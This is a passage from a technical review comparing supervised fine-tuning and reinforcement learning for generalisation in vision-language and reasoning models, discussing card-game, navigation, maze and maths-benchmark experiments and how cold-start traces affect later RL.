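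For each task, the team first fine-tuned the model to get a starting checkpoint. From there it either continued SFT or switched to RL with proximal policy optimisation, the predecessor of GRPO, and gave both the same amount of computation. These are the results for the versions with images, in per cent:

| Test | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, changed rule | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
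| Cards, changed colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation, changed rule | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Navigation, other cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

The pattern was the same in the text-only versions when the rule changed. RL raised the card score from 11.5 to 15.0 and the navigation score from 80.8 to 91.8, whereas more SFT lowered the same starting scores to 3.4 and 1.3.

RL did better in every comparison, but some of the gains are small. With a score of 14.2% on the card game, the model still failed about six hands in seven. The navigation scores for the changed rule are based on single moves. A model that gets 45% of its moves right would complete a ten-move route about three times in 10,000. Chu and colleagues report that neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes in this test.

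The result for other cities is much stronger. Those percentages match 3, 2 and 14 complete routes out of 18. The drop after SFT is a single route, too small to be meaningful, but the gain of eleven routes after RL is hard to explain by a lucky choice of routes.

The picture version of the card game has another problem. SFT never learned it well even under the training rule. The team tried ten more SFT runs, with different learning rates and different parts of the model frozen, and none climbed past about 30%. So the low scores on changed cards partly reflect a model that couldn't play the original game. (The team also found that RL improved the model's recognition of the cards and SFT worsened it.)

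The test itself may also contain a mistake. In the changed-rule prompts printed in the paper's appendix, the task description gives the new card values, but the answer template further down still counts the face cards as 10. The error may be only in the printed figures. If it was also in the prompts used in the test, the models received contradictory instructions, and the low scores of all three would be less surprising.

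Matching RL and SFT on computation also gave them different amounts of training data, because RL uses part of its computation to generate attempts. By the team's formula, a training token in the card game takes three times as much computation in RL as in SFT, so the continued SFT run trained on about three times as many tokens of the same narrow task.

### RL needed the supervised stage

Chu's team also tried RL on the text-only card game without any SFT, and no run improved. The original Llama model gave long, unstructured replies. In one example, it started to write a Python program instead of an equation, and the checking program found no answer to reward. This is an extreme case of the empty-group problem. The developers note on the project's code page that other models might not need SFT first. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, did not.

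One navigation checkpoint had so much SFT on compass directions that it got fewer than 1% of its moves right under the changed rule, and RL couldn't bring that score back up. In one of the paper's examples, an over-trained model answers "northwest" although the prompt allows only "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right".

That failure makes sense given what RL rewards here. The rule for a jack's value is the same in every training prompt, so a model that always treats a jack as 10 gets the same reward as one that reads the rule. RL can therefore improve the arithmetic and preserve the model's tendency to use the stated rule, but the reward gives the model no incentive to regain that tendency once SFT has destroyed it. On this reading, much of RL's advantage under a changed rule comes from damaging the starting checkpoint's existing abilities less than SFT does.

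### The effect of several attempts

When one of Chu's models wrote a wrong equation, the checking program reported the error and the model could try again, up to five times per hand. The limit in navigation was two. A hand counts as solved if any attempt succeeds.

The number of attempts mattered a lot. In the text-only card game, with the same amount of computation throughout, RL improved the changed-rule score by this much:

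| Attempts allowed | Gain from RL, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2.15 |
| 5 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 5.99 |

With a single attempt, RL hardly generalised to the new rule. Some of the increase comes simply from allowing ten tries at a hand instead of three. If the five attempts were independent, the 14.2% in the picture version would correspond to a success rate of about 3.0% per attempt, compared with 2.3% for the starting checkpoint and 1.1% after more SFT.

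The SFT models seem to have had the same retries, since the paper uses one scoring rule for both methods. However, they had trained only on correct first answers and had never seen feedback that an answer was wrong, whereas the RL models had practised with such feedback. To check whether this explains the gap, Chu's team ran SFT on text-only dialogues that included errors and the checker's replies, and the score under changed rules still fell. The team concluded that memorisation comes from the nature of SFT and not from the data.

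### A rule that never changes in training

That conclusion is too strong, because the extra dialogues contained different mistakes but all used the same rule. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the text-only card game with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and varied other parts of the data.

The researchers first checked what SFT had broken by giving the model a new rule for face cards in the prompt but scoring its equations by the old one. After SFT on answers alone, Llama solved 68% of these hands, close to its 71% in the ordinary game, but none when the scoring followed the new rule. It could still play, but it had stopped using the sentence about face cards, which had been identical in all its training examples. Qwen didn't show this pattern in the card game, though both models did in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, when the researchers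 renamed the moves.

Lin's team then changed the training data in two ways. It varied the value of the face cards from one example to the next, and it replaced bare answers with reasoning traces. These are Llama's success rates in per cent:

| Training | Training rule | All face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| SFT on answers, varied rules | 82 | 64 | 6 |
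| SFT on traces | 96 | 91 | 86 |
| SFT on traces, varied rules | 97 | 93 | 89 |
| Brief SFT on traces, then RL | 92 | 87 | 76 |

Training on varied rules taught the model to read the rule, which is why the middle column rises from 0 to 64. It barely improved results under the rule that Chu's team had tested. That rule gives the cards new values and also requires the model to calculate with numbers above 10, which the training hands don't contain. Training on traces did improve results under that rule, even when the rule in training never changed. Qwen's results under that rule are similar, with 86% for SFT on traces and 80% for RL.

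This experiment shows that SFT can teach a skill that survives a change of rule, which contradicts the claim that SFT inherently fails to do so. It doesn't show that SFT is better than RL in general. The traces came from a Qwen3-8B model that had itself been trained with RL on the same game, so the SFT models were copying a solution that RL had found. The team also picked each method's best checkpoint by its average score on these tests. And RL still did clearly better on one harder variant with five cards, where Llama solved 37% after RL and 23% after the best SFT.

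It also shows how much Chu's supervised stage differs from a modern cold start. Their model learned to output the cards, their values and an equation, with no reasoning in between. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) also points out that the reasoning traces were missing.

### Reason-RFT and questions of an unfamiliar type

Tan, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning traces on images in *Reason-RFT*. They trained Qwen2-VL models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters in four ways: SFT on answers, SFT on traces, GRPO without a cold start, and GRPO after a cold start on 1,600 traces. Chu's picture experiments did not include the third method, direct RL.

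In one of their tasks, counting, the model sees a scene with 3D blocks and answers questions such as how many objects would remain if the red cubes were removed. The 35,000 training questions include additions, subtractions, several subtractions in a row, and trick questions where the change doesn't affect the objects being counted. The 1,000 test questions use scenes with different objects, and three-quarters of them belong to types that appeared in training. The rest, which Tan's team calls "unencountered", combine addition and subtraction in one question. No training question does this, so these questions test whether the model can combine two familiar operations.

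| Training | 2B, familiar types | 2B, unencountered | 7B, familiar types | 7B, unencountered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | 0.0 | 54.5 | 4.8 |
| SFT on answers | 51.1 | 5.2 | 42.5 | 8.0 |
| SFT on traces | 49.7 | 36.8 | 45.3 | 33.6 |
| Direct RL | 58.0 | 5.2 | 63.6 | 21.2 |
| Cold start, then RL | 60.0 | 28.4 | 56.1 | 35.6 |

For the small model, direct RL was the second-best method on familiar types but did not help on the new type, mixed questions. The model almost never solved a mixed question before training, and none of the training questions required it to learn how. Traces show one operation after another, and the model seems able to extend this procedure. SFT on answers doesn't teach the procedure, so the benefit comes from the traces and not from SFT itself. The larger model had partial success on mixed questions with direct RL.

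SFT's lead over the two-stage recipe is much less certain in the 2B model. There are only 250 mixed questions, and Tan's team published scores from several points in training. During SFT on traces, the 2B model's score on these questions fluctuated between 22.4% and 38.0%. The two-stage model reached 39.2% early in its RL stage, above SFT's highest score, then declined to 28.4% while its score on familiar types rose from about 55% to 60%. If the team had stopped RL early, the two-stage recipe would have come first. RL seems to have slowly improved performance on familiar types at the expense of a skill that its training questions never used. The 7B model showed no such decline.

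SFT on traces also used far more traces, since it made a full pass over the training set while the cold start used only 1,600. Those 1,600 were still enough to raise the 2B model from the 5.2% it reached with direct RL to roughly 30–40%, which is perhaps the most useful result for anyone designing a cold start.

### A changed viewpoint

Another of Tan's tasks is closer to Chu's changed-look test. The model is given two pictures of a scene, one from before and one from after some objects have changed, and lists the changes, such as a new colour or position. Both pictures show the scene from the front in training, but in the test the second picture shows it from the left or the right. The side-view scores here are the average of the left and right scores.

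| Training | 2B, front | 2B, side | 7B, front | 7B, side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 77.4 | 49.8 | 82.2 | 54.6 |
| SFT on traces | 64.4 | 43.0 | 81.3 | 47.9 |
| Direct RL | 42.1 | 33.7 | 67.7 | 56.7 |
| Cold start, then RL | 74.6 | 64.1 | 80.0 | 59.0 |

This time SFT on traces did badly, and the two-stage recipe scored highest on the side view for both models. Direct RL lost the fewest points when the viewpoint changed, but the 2B model trained this way had learned so little of the task that it still scored lowest. Comparisons that report only the drop can be misleading, because a small drop means little if the score was low to begin with.

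The reward mattered about as much as the training method. In the standard version, a step in the list earned credit only if the kind of change, the object and the new value were all correct. When Tan's team gave partial credit for partly correct steps, the 7B two-stage model's front-view score rose slightly to 80.9, but its side-view score fell from 59.0 to 52.9. When the team instead subtracted points for such steps, the front-view score fell to 75.0 and the side-view score rose to 64.0. On the side view, which is the out-of-distribution test, these versions of RL after a cold start differ by up to 11 points, while SFT on answers and the standard two-stage recipe differ by less than five.

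Broader cold-start data didn't help either, at least on geometry. The 7B two-stage model scored 49.3 on problems from an unfamiliar collection when its cold-start traces came from geometry problems, and 40.3 when it used a mixture of traces from general visual puzzles. Direct RL scored 54.8.

### Learning to use a second look

Chu's RL models gained from repeated attempts, but such attempts help only if a model makes use of them. *Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, from July 2026, studies how to train models to do so. In one task, the model points to an item in a table by giving pixel coordinates. It gets back a close-up with a red dot where it pointed, and either corrects itself or stops. It trains on the headers of small tables, and the out-of-distribution tests use larger tables, the cells inside a table, bar charts and scatter plots.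 In the other task, the model plans the shortest path through a maze and sees its path drawn on the map. It trains on mazes up to five squares wide and is tested on mazes six and seven squares wide.

Asking an untrained model to check its work didn't help on the unfamiliar tables and charts. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 8.8% with or without such a prompt, and it often repeated its previous coordinates. The prompt helped Qwen3-VL-4B in the mazes, raising its score from 8.4% to 34.0% on the small ones but only from 2.2% to 5.6% on the larger ones.

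The researchers therefore began with SFT on examples that included corrections of a deliberate mistake. They followed it either with plain GRPO, which rewarded only a correct final answer, or with their own method, VRRL. VRRL makes three changes to GRPO:

- It updates the model only on a randomly chosen later part of each dialogue, so the model trains on recovering from early mistakes and not on making them.
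- It saves failed dialogues and starts some new attempts from the point just before the model gave up.
- It gives partial credit to attempts that move closer to the right answer.

The table gives the average accuracy on the out-of-distribution tests:

| Training | Tables and charts, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Tables and charts, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mazes, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Mazes, Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
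| SFT with corrections | 22.5 | 49.9 | 25.9 | 40.8 |
| Then plain GRPO | 40.0 | 73.2 | 26.0 | 36.0 |
| Then VRRL | 45.7 | 78.4 | 39.2 | 52.2 |

The results on tables and charts agree with Chu's. Adding RL to SFT helped a great deal on images that looked different from the training data. But on larger mazes, plain GRPO did not improve one model and made the other worse. On the largest mazes, the Qwen3 model's accuracy fell from 21.2% to 10.4%.

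After SFT, the Qwen3 model took 4.6 turns on average in the large mazes, and its corrections added 11 points. After plain GRPO, it took exactly two turns, the minimum (one to answer and one to stop), and corrections added nothing. Corrections had added only about one point on the small training mazes, which were too easy to need them, so GRPO did little to reinforce a skill that would have helped on harder mazes. After VRRL, the model still took extra turns, which added 23 points.

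Partial credit helped in VRRL but hurt in *Reason-RFT*, perhaps because the two give it for different things. *Reason-RFT* rewarded incomplete final answers, whereas VRRL rewards getting closer over several tries, a habit that is also useful on unfamiliar pictures. Nobody has tested the two kinds of partial credit side by side.

All of the RL models in this study started from SFT, so the study can't show what direct RL would have done. It also covers only Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters, and it relies on an environment that can draw the model's answer on the picture, which isn't available for most questions about photographs.

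### From small tasks to ordinary training

Small tasks are useful for disproving general claims, because one counterexample is enough. A maze experiment shows that RL doesn't always generalise better than the SFT before it, and a card game shows that SFT doesn't always memorise. Failures on small tasks are also easy to trace, as with the ignored sentence about face cards.

These tests are much less useful for predicting how large an effect a developer should expect. Chu's SFT data repeated a single prompt template, whereas a cold start like OpenMMReasoner's, with 874,000 examples from many sources, gives a model far less opportunity to learn to ignore the instructions. A score on a changed card rule also depends on both reading the instruction and doing the arithmetic, and ordinary visual questions may be difficult for other reasons.

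More realistic experiments do find a gap between RL and SFT, which again depends on the data. Lu and Feng (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, attribute the gap in vision-language models to RL's implicit preference for questions of medium difficulty. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained text-only models on mathematics and tested them on other kinds of reasoning. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, more than SFT on one correct solution per question did. SFT caught up when trained on as many solutions as RL had sampled, about 138,000, most of them wrong. With the right mixture of sources it outperformed RL, but 90% of that mixture came from a model already trained with RL.

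## Comparisons on mathematics benchmarks with and without the supervised stage

A standard benchmark draws questions from many sources, so no single habit, such as always counting a jack as 10, determines the score. In 2025 three teams used visual mathematics benchmarks to test whether a cold start improves the reinforcement learning (RL) that follows, and reached different conclusions. In April, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT or RL?*, reported that it harms the later RL. In May, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start*, reported that the two stages together beat either one alone. In December, Yu and colleagues found that the benefit depends on the model and nearly disappears for the strongest model they trained. *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* (2025) had already described the evidence as "inconsistent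 and controversial" by July.

All three teams trained small Qwen models. Yu's team used the same four models that Chen's team had used, so a difference in models can't be the whole explanation.

### A cold start that lowered every score

Chen's team built the VLAA-Thinking dataset from nine existing collections of images and questions. DeepSeek-R1 wrote reasoning traces from captions, as it did for Vision-R1, and another model checked the final answers. The team treated words such as "wait", "hmm" and "mistake" in a trace as signs of a hard question. It put questions whose traces contained such words into the RL set (about 25,000 questions) and traces without them into the SFT set (about 126,000). The filter may have missed some traces, because one that the paper prints as an SFT example contains the words "Wait, but I should make sure".

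These are the average scores of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on six mathematics and logic benchmarks:

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 31.8 |
| SFT on 25,000 traces | 21.6 |
| SFT on 55,000 traces with self-correcting words | 21.3 |
| SFT on 126,000 traces | 12.7 |
| GRPO without a cold start | 35.4 |

Every version of SFT lowered the model's score by at least ten points, and the largest training set lowered it the most. Model size made little difference. After SFT on all 126,000 traces, scores fell by an average of 45% for the two 7-billion-parameter models and 47% for the two smaller ones.

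A model can get worse after SFT and still finish ahead after RL, as Vision-R1 did. To test this, the team trained Qwen2-VL-7B with GRPO, with and without first doing SFT on 25,000 traces. They used both the instruction-tuned version and the version from before instruction tuning.

| Starting model | GRPO alone | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 32.5 | 19.8 |
| Not instruction-tuned | 30.7 | 25.7 |

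The cold start lowered the score on all six benchmarks for both versions. The instruction-tuned model scored 28.8 before the two-stage training and nine points lower after it. The cold start also lowered its score more than the other version's, which the team takes as a sign that SFT had damaged its ability to follow instructions. Smaller cold starts didn't help Qwen2.5-VL-3B either. With 5,000 traces, its final score was 13.5% lower than with GRPO alone, and with 10,000 it was hardly better.

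The training rewards don't fit the usual argument for a cold start, that early successes give RL something to learn from. After a cold start on 10,000 traces, the model began GRPO with an average reward of about 0.20, compared with 0.05 without a cold start. But it finished at about 0.35, while the model without a cold start reached about 0.5. That model's low starting reward probably had more to do with answer format than with ability. Responses received zero reward whenever the scoring program couldn't find an answer, and the model soon learned the required format by trial and error.

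### Pseudo reasoning paths

Chen's team blames what it calls pseudo reasoning paths, traces that imitate an expert model's pauses, expressions of doubt and reconsideration, but whose steps are long-winded, uninformative or wrong. It argues that once a model has learned this style, the model keeps producing similar traces during RL and explores few alternatives. The team regards reconsideration in its RL-only models as authentic because those models did not learn it from SFT traces.

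The scores show that this SFT did harm, but not that pseudo reasoning caused it. Models that had learned to misread pictures, or to ramble until they reached the output limit, could have produced the same scores. The team offers example answers and the reward curves as evidence, but has no measure that separates an imitated second thought from a real one.

Chen and colleagues are less critical of SFT in the journal version of their paper. They write that it can help models that struggle to follow reasoning instructions, and that a minimal amount is enough. They still report that combining SFT with GRPO lowers performance.

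### Two stages that beat either one alone

Wei's team took about 50,000 questions from 13 datasets, covering geometry, charts, tables and school science. For its main cold start, it asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a larger relative of the models in training, to solve each question from the image. It allowed up to 24 attempts and kept one correct answer. The smaller models made three passes over these traces, then trained with GRPO on the same questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table gives average scores on MathVision, MathVerse, MathVista and We-Math:

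| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 49.5 |
| SFT | 49.5 | 53.6 |
| GRPO | 48.8 | 55.1 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 50.8 | 55.7 |

The cold start added two points over GRPO alone on the smaller model, but only 0.6 on the larger 7B model. That small lead depends on We-Math, where the two-stage model scored 2.6 points higher. Direct RL was very slightly ahead on the average of the other three benchmarks.

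Wei's team also tried other ways of writing the traces, all for the 3B model:

- **Smaller teacher:** Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved the questions instead of the 32B model.
- **Caption first:** the trace opens with a description of the image, followed by a correct solution.
- **Reflection:** the trace gives a wrong solution, then a stock sentence that begins with "Wait", then a correct solution.
- **Self-critique:** the teacher writes a draft, comments on its weaknesses and then gives a final answer.

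| Traces used for the cold start | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| No cold start | – | 48.8 |
| 32B teacher | 49.5 | 50.8 |
| 7B teacher | 47.5 | 50.0 |
| Reflection | 47.4 | 48.7 |
| Caption first | 46.3 | 48.9 |
| Self-critique | 45.9 | 49.5 |

Two of the five cold starts ended within about a tenth of a point of direct RL. The benefit therefore depends on the traces, even when they all come from Qwen models and end in correct answers. The team also concludes that a better score after SFT predicts a better final score. That holds for the two plain teachers at the top, but the other three types finished in the reverse of their order after SFT. Zhang's team found much the same with OpenMMReasoner, where two cold starts with equal scores led to quite different results after RL.

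SFT on only traces with wrong answers still raised the 3B model's score from 40.0 to 45.2, compared with 49.5 for SFT on correct traces. The model must have learned something other than correct mathematics, such as working step by step or putting its answer in the required place. After GRPO, however, this model reached only 48.3, slightly below the score for GRPO without a cold start.

### Second thoughts before reinforcement learning

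Many developers had treated the "aha moment", in which a model stops and reconsiders, as a sign that RL was teaching the model to reason. Wei's team looked for such moments in Qwen2.5-VL-7B before any further training, by sampling 16 answers to each MathVision question and searching them for words such as "re-evaluate" and "re-check".

| Model | Answers with such words | Accuracy of those answers |
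|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.1% | 20.2% |
| Trained by Chen's team with GRPO | 6.6% | 19.0% |
| MM-Eureka, trained with GRPO by other developers | 12.0% | 18.7% |

The original model already used these phrases of reconsideration, and Chen et al.'s training hardly changed how often it did so, which weakens their claim that the phrases are authentic products of RL. The phrases don't indicate better answers either, since all three models scored between 25% and 28% on MathVision overall. But that comparison doesn't show that reconsidering makes answers worse, because a difficult question can lead a model both to reconsider and to answer wrongly.

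Wei's team provided better evidence in a further experiment. They fine-tuned the 3B model on either 10,000 correct traces that contained second thoughts or 10,000 random traces from the same teacher, then applied GRPO. The random traces gave better results, so developers who choose traces because they contain "wait", as Huang's team did for Vision-R1, may be using the wrong criterion.

### A benefit that shrinks on stronger models

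Yu's team used the same question sources and the same two Qwen teachers as Wei's team, so its experiments extend Wei's more than they independently confirm them. But it trained and scored the models with partly different software, and its results for the two models that both teams trained with GRPO are within about a point of Wei's.

These are the average scores on the same four benchmarks, with the models in order of their original score:

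| Training | Qwen2-VL-2B | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 39.1 | 41.5 | 48.9 |
| SFT | 33.0 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 53.6 |
| GRPO | 31.4 | 45.7 | 47.8 | 54.2 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 34.7 | 50.2 | 51.2 | 55.2 |
| DAPO | 31.0 | 47.0 | 49.7 | 56.0 |
| SFT, then DAPO | 38.0 | 50.6 | 51.3 | 55.9 |

Adding a cold start before GRPO raised scores by 3.3, 4.5, 3.4 and 1.0 points, from the weakest model to the strongest. Adding it before DAPO changed them by 7.0, 3.6, 1.6 and −0.1 points. The benefit declines steadily for DAPO, but for GRPO most of the decline occurs at the strongest model. Chen's results agree in one respect, since direct GRPO did not improve Qwen2-VL-2B, which scored 20.5 before and 20.3 after.

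Yu's team attributes the pattern to groups with no correct rollout but doesn't report how many there were. The average scores also make this explanation less obvious than it sounds. If the 2B model had a 30% chance of answering each question correctly, 97% of its groups of ten rollouts would contain both right and wrong answers. The explanation works only if the model's correct answers were concentrated on a few questions, or if the training questions were much harder for it than the test questions.

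The decline may also have occurred because the teachers stayed the same while the students got stronger. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was both the strongest student and one of the two teachers, so it was learning partly from its own answers, from which it had little to learn. If so, the benefit would depend on how much stronger the teacher is than the student, and a better teacher could help a strong model too.

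In *MMFineReason* (2026), SFT raised the MathVision score of Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer and much stronger model, from 53.9 to 67.6, and RL then lowered it slightly. The gain is measured against the original model, not against direct RL, but it is far too large to be consistent with a general rule that strong models have little to learn from SFT.

A model's starting score can also be a poor guide to its strength. In *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026), a text-only project on mathematics in Swahili, the developers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with and without SFT before GRPO:

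| Model | Original | GRPO alone | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 40.8 | 51.2 | 57.6 |
| 14B | 52.8 | 53.6 | 65.6 |
| 32B | 32.0 | 68.8 | 70.8 |

The largest model had the lowest original score but gained the most from direct RL and the least from a cold start. The developers suggest, but did not test, that the 32B model could learn the required output format during GRPO. Each result comes from one run, and the differences at 8B and 32B are small relative to the uncertainty. But a model can score low because it can't do the mathematics or because it hasn't learned how to present the answer, and it needs to learn mathematics from a teacher only in the first case.

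### Two thousand traces and twenty thousand questions

Yu's team then varied the amount of data. With 1,000 to 5,000 examples, SFT beat GRPO on every model. Between 10,000 and 20,000, GRPO kept improving while SFT levelled off or declined slightly. SFT on 2,000 traces roughly matched GRPO on 20,000 questions.

That last comparison counts only questions, not the solutions the student processed in training. SFT made ten passes over its 2,000 traces, so the student trained on 20,000 solutions, counting repeats. GRPO ran for 200 steps with a batch size of 512 and ten rollouts per question. If the batch size counts questions, as is usual, the student generated about a million answers, and SFT took far less of its computation than the tenfold difference in questions suggests. This leaves out the computation the teacher used to generate the traces, and a developer without a stronger model to copy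 can't make this saving.

The fixed 200 steps also put GRPO at a disadvantage on small datasets. By the same calculation, it made about 100 passes over a set of 1,000 questions and about five over a set of 20,000. Some of SFT's lead on the small datasets may come from GRPO memorising the few questions it had.

### Rewards that rise while accuracy falls

Overtraining of this kind would also explain what Yu's team calls deceptive rewards. In runs that trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 5,000 or 10,000 questions, rewards kept rising after test accuracy had begun to fall. The team describes this as reward hacking, which usually means exploiting a flaw in how the reward is calculated. But the reward in these runs mostly checks the final answer against the known one, so a high reward means that the model gets its training questions right. If these runs also lasted 200 steps, the model saw each question between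 10 and 20 times, and memorisation seems more likely than reward hacking.

Across Yu's settings, models with a cold start ended with lower training rewards than models without one, but did as well or better on the tests. In Chen's experiments, the cold start lowered both the final reward and the test scores. A developer who looked only at the reward would wrongly conclude that the cold start had failed in Yu's models.

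### Transfer to text and to other visual tasks

Yu's team also tested the trained models on three text-only benchmarks, MATH-500 and two that cover academic subjects, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. All the training questions came from multimodal datasets. SFT improved on the original 7B model, and GRPO alone scored slightly below SFT. SFT followed by GRPO matched or beat SFT, so starting from a fine-tuned model did not make RL less effective on text.

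These are the average scores on the five general visual benchmarks, which require little mathematical reasoning:

| Training | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 63.5 | 69.3 |
| SFT | 66.4 | 65.0 | 67.4 |
| GRPO | 65.3 | 65.5 | 67.1 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 66.7 | 66.1 | 67.5 |
| DAPO | 65.8 | 62.1 | 65.8 |
| SFT, then DAPO | 66.7 | 66.3 | 66.9 |

The two weaker models usually improved, but every method lowered the strongest model's average. In all six comparisons, RL after a cold start scored higher than the same RL without one, though mostly by about a point.

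The strongest model's losses come largely from two open-ended tests, MMVet and MMVet-Hard. On the other three benchmarks, its average was 76.1 before training, 77.0 after direct GRPO and 73.9 after SFT. The usual claim that RL preserves old skills better than SFT therefore holds for these three tests but not for the full set of five.

The scoring method may account for some of the loss on the open-ended tests. For the original model, another language model extracted the answer from the full reply, but for the trained models, Yu's team took only the text between the answer tags. MMVet gives partial credit for how much of a reference answer the reply covers, so a trained model that explained a joke fully in its trace and then wrote a short answer could lose points even if its ability hadn't declined. The team didn't rescore the full replies, so the size of this effect is unknown.

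### The same model with opposite results

Qwen2-VL-7B is the most useful model for comparing Chen's verdict with Yu's. Both teams tested it on MathVista and MathVision:

| Qwen2-VL-7B | MathVista, Chen | MathVista, Yu | MathVision, Chen | MathVision, Yu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.6 | 59.4 | 19.2 | 19.0 |
| GRPO alone | 59.6 | 61.9 | 19.8 | 22.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 43.7 | 68.7 | 14.7 | 24.9 |

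The teams' scores for the original model are within about two points of each other, and their scores after direct RL are also close. After a cold start, their MathVista scores differ by 25 points. Both teams started from the same model, so its strength can't explain this gap. Chen's use of stricter scores on We-Math and DynaMath lowers the six-benchmark averages, but it doesn't affect the two benchmarks compared here.

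The difference must therefore come from the supervised stage, the RL after it, or the way the teams scored the cold-started models. Their recipes differed in all three:

| | Chen | Yu |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the traces | DeepSeek-R1, from captions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 32B, from images |
| Traces before RL | 25,000 | About 50,000 |
| Passes over the traces | 1 | 3 |
| Questions for RL | About 25,000 | About 30,000 |
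| Passes over the questions | 1 | 2 |
| Rollouts per question | 4 | 10 |

### Distance between teacher and student

The most likely cause is the training traces. Yu's student models learned from models in their own family, whose answers were probably fairly similar to their own. Chen's students learned from DeepSeek-R1, and the team's selection method made the mismatch worse. For its smaller SFT sets, the team used two small Qwen models to measure each trace's perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns the text a lower probability. It kept the traces with the highest perplexity because it expected models to learn more from harder examples.

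That rule picks the 25,000 traces that Qwen was least likely to write. Unlikely tokens also dominate the SFT loss, so these traces change the model's weights most. Some traces may be unlikely because they are bad, for example if R1 reasoned from a caption that didn't match the picture. Chen's finding that even 5,000 traces do harm therefore applies to the 5,000 least likely ones, and a random 5,000 might have been harmless. But the selection can't be the only problem, because the full set of 126,000 had no such filter and did even more damage when the team used it for SFT alone.

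Qwen models' scores also fell in other projects that fine-tuned them on traces from existing datasets. In *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL models of both sizes did worse on average after SFT on LLaVA-CoT, whose traces follow a fixed four-part layout. Chen's team also took about 47,000 of its SFT examples from LLaVA-CoT. *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) reports a video result much like Chen's. A Qwen2.5-VL model averaged 62.6 on three benchmarks before training, 64.6 after direct RL and 59.8 after SFT and RL. Its developers left out SFT, partly because good traces are expensive to collect and often noisy.

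Vision-R1 fits this explanation only partly. Its traces also came from DeepSeek-R1 and lowered the score at first, but the cold start helped after RL. Unfamiliar traces seem to explain the drop after SFT better than the final result, which also depends on whether RL can reverse that drop. For Vision-R1, Huang's team designed length limits for this purpose and trained for 200 steps. Chen's team trained for 49 steps and generated about 100,000 answers, compared with roughly 600,000 in Yu's main GRPO runs. Longer training might have helped Chen's models recover, though their rewards were improving only slowly.

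Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond SFT-to-RL* that SFT can move a model away from its original way of writing without bringing it all the way to its teacher's, and that this can hurt strong models more. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on about 1.4 million traces from Gemini models. Before RL, they added a stage that trained the model on its own answers, with separate networks scoring how closely its image descriptions and its reasoning resembled Gemini's. This raised the final average by 4.4 points for the 4B model and 6.0 points for the 8B model, compared with going straight from SFT to GRPO. Because the added stage moved the models towards the teacher rather than back to where they started, at least some of the harm from SFT may come from incomplete imitation. But the extra training itself may account for some of the gain, and two model sizes are too few to show whether the effect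 grows with model strength.

### Traces written from captions

DeepSeek-R1 reasoned from captions without seeing the pictures, but Chen instructed it to write as if it had seen them and never to mention a caption. A model that imitates R1's guesses about details missing from a caption learns to state things about a picture that it can't see there. *OpenVLThinker* gives this as the reason that copying text-only reasoners often makes vision-language models worse.

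Chen's team excluded GeoQA170K, a large geometry collection, from the SFT set because the captions repeatedly described things that weren't in the diagrams, but it used about 6,500 of those questions for RL. As a result, only a fifth of the SFT examples are mathematical, compared with three-fifths of the RL questions. Most of the SFT traces are about scientific figures, documents and everyday scenes, while the tests are about mathematics and logic. This mismatch could explain a lack of improvement, but hardly a loss of 19 points.

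Vision-R1 used captions and still benefited from its cold start, perhaps because its captions drew on a rough solution, so using captions can't alone determine whether a cold start helps. None of these teams ran a direct test, which would have one multimodal teacher model answer the same questions from images and from captions, then compare students trained on each set of answers.

### Answers that never arrive

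Chen's team cut off every answer at 800 tokens when testing its models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in reinforcement learning, warns that such a limit can give a reasoning model zero for a question it was about to answer correctly. Models with a cold start are the most likely to lose marks this way because they write the longest answers. In Chen's GRPO runs, the longest came from the model trained on 10,000 SFT traces.

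*Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?* (2026), a study of visual reasoning in Turkish, shows how much the source of SFT traces can affect accuracy. After SFT on traces from one source, a model solved 48.8% of 400 test questions and left 1% unanswered. After SFT on traces from another source, it solved 30.5% and left 42% unanswered, often because it had begun to repeat itself. The second version was right on 53% of the questions it answered, compared with 49% for the first. The questions the second version answered may have been easier, but the missing answers are enough to account for the whole drop.

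Something similar could have happened to Chen's models. The 800-token limit could explain the whole 25-point gap on MathVista only if it cut off at least a quarter of the answers. The team doesn't report how many answers were cut off. The SFT traces printed in the paper are a few hundred words long at most and would fit within the limit, so the limit would matter mainly if the models wrote much more than their teacher or got stuck in loops.

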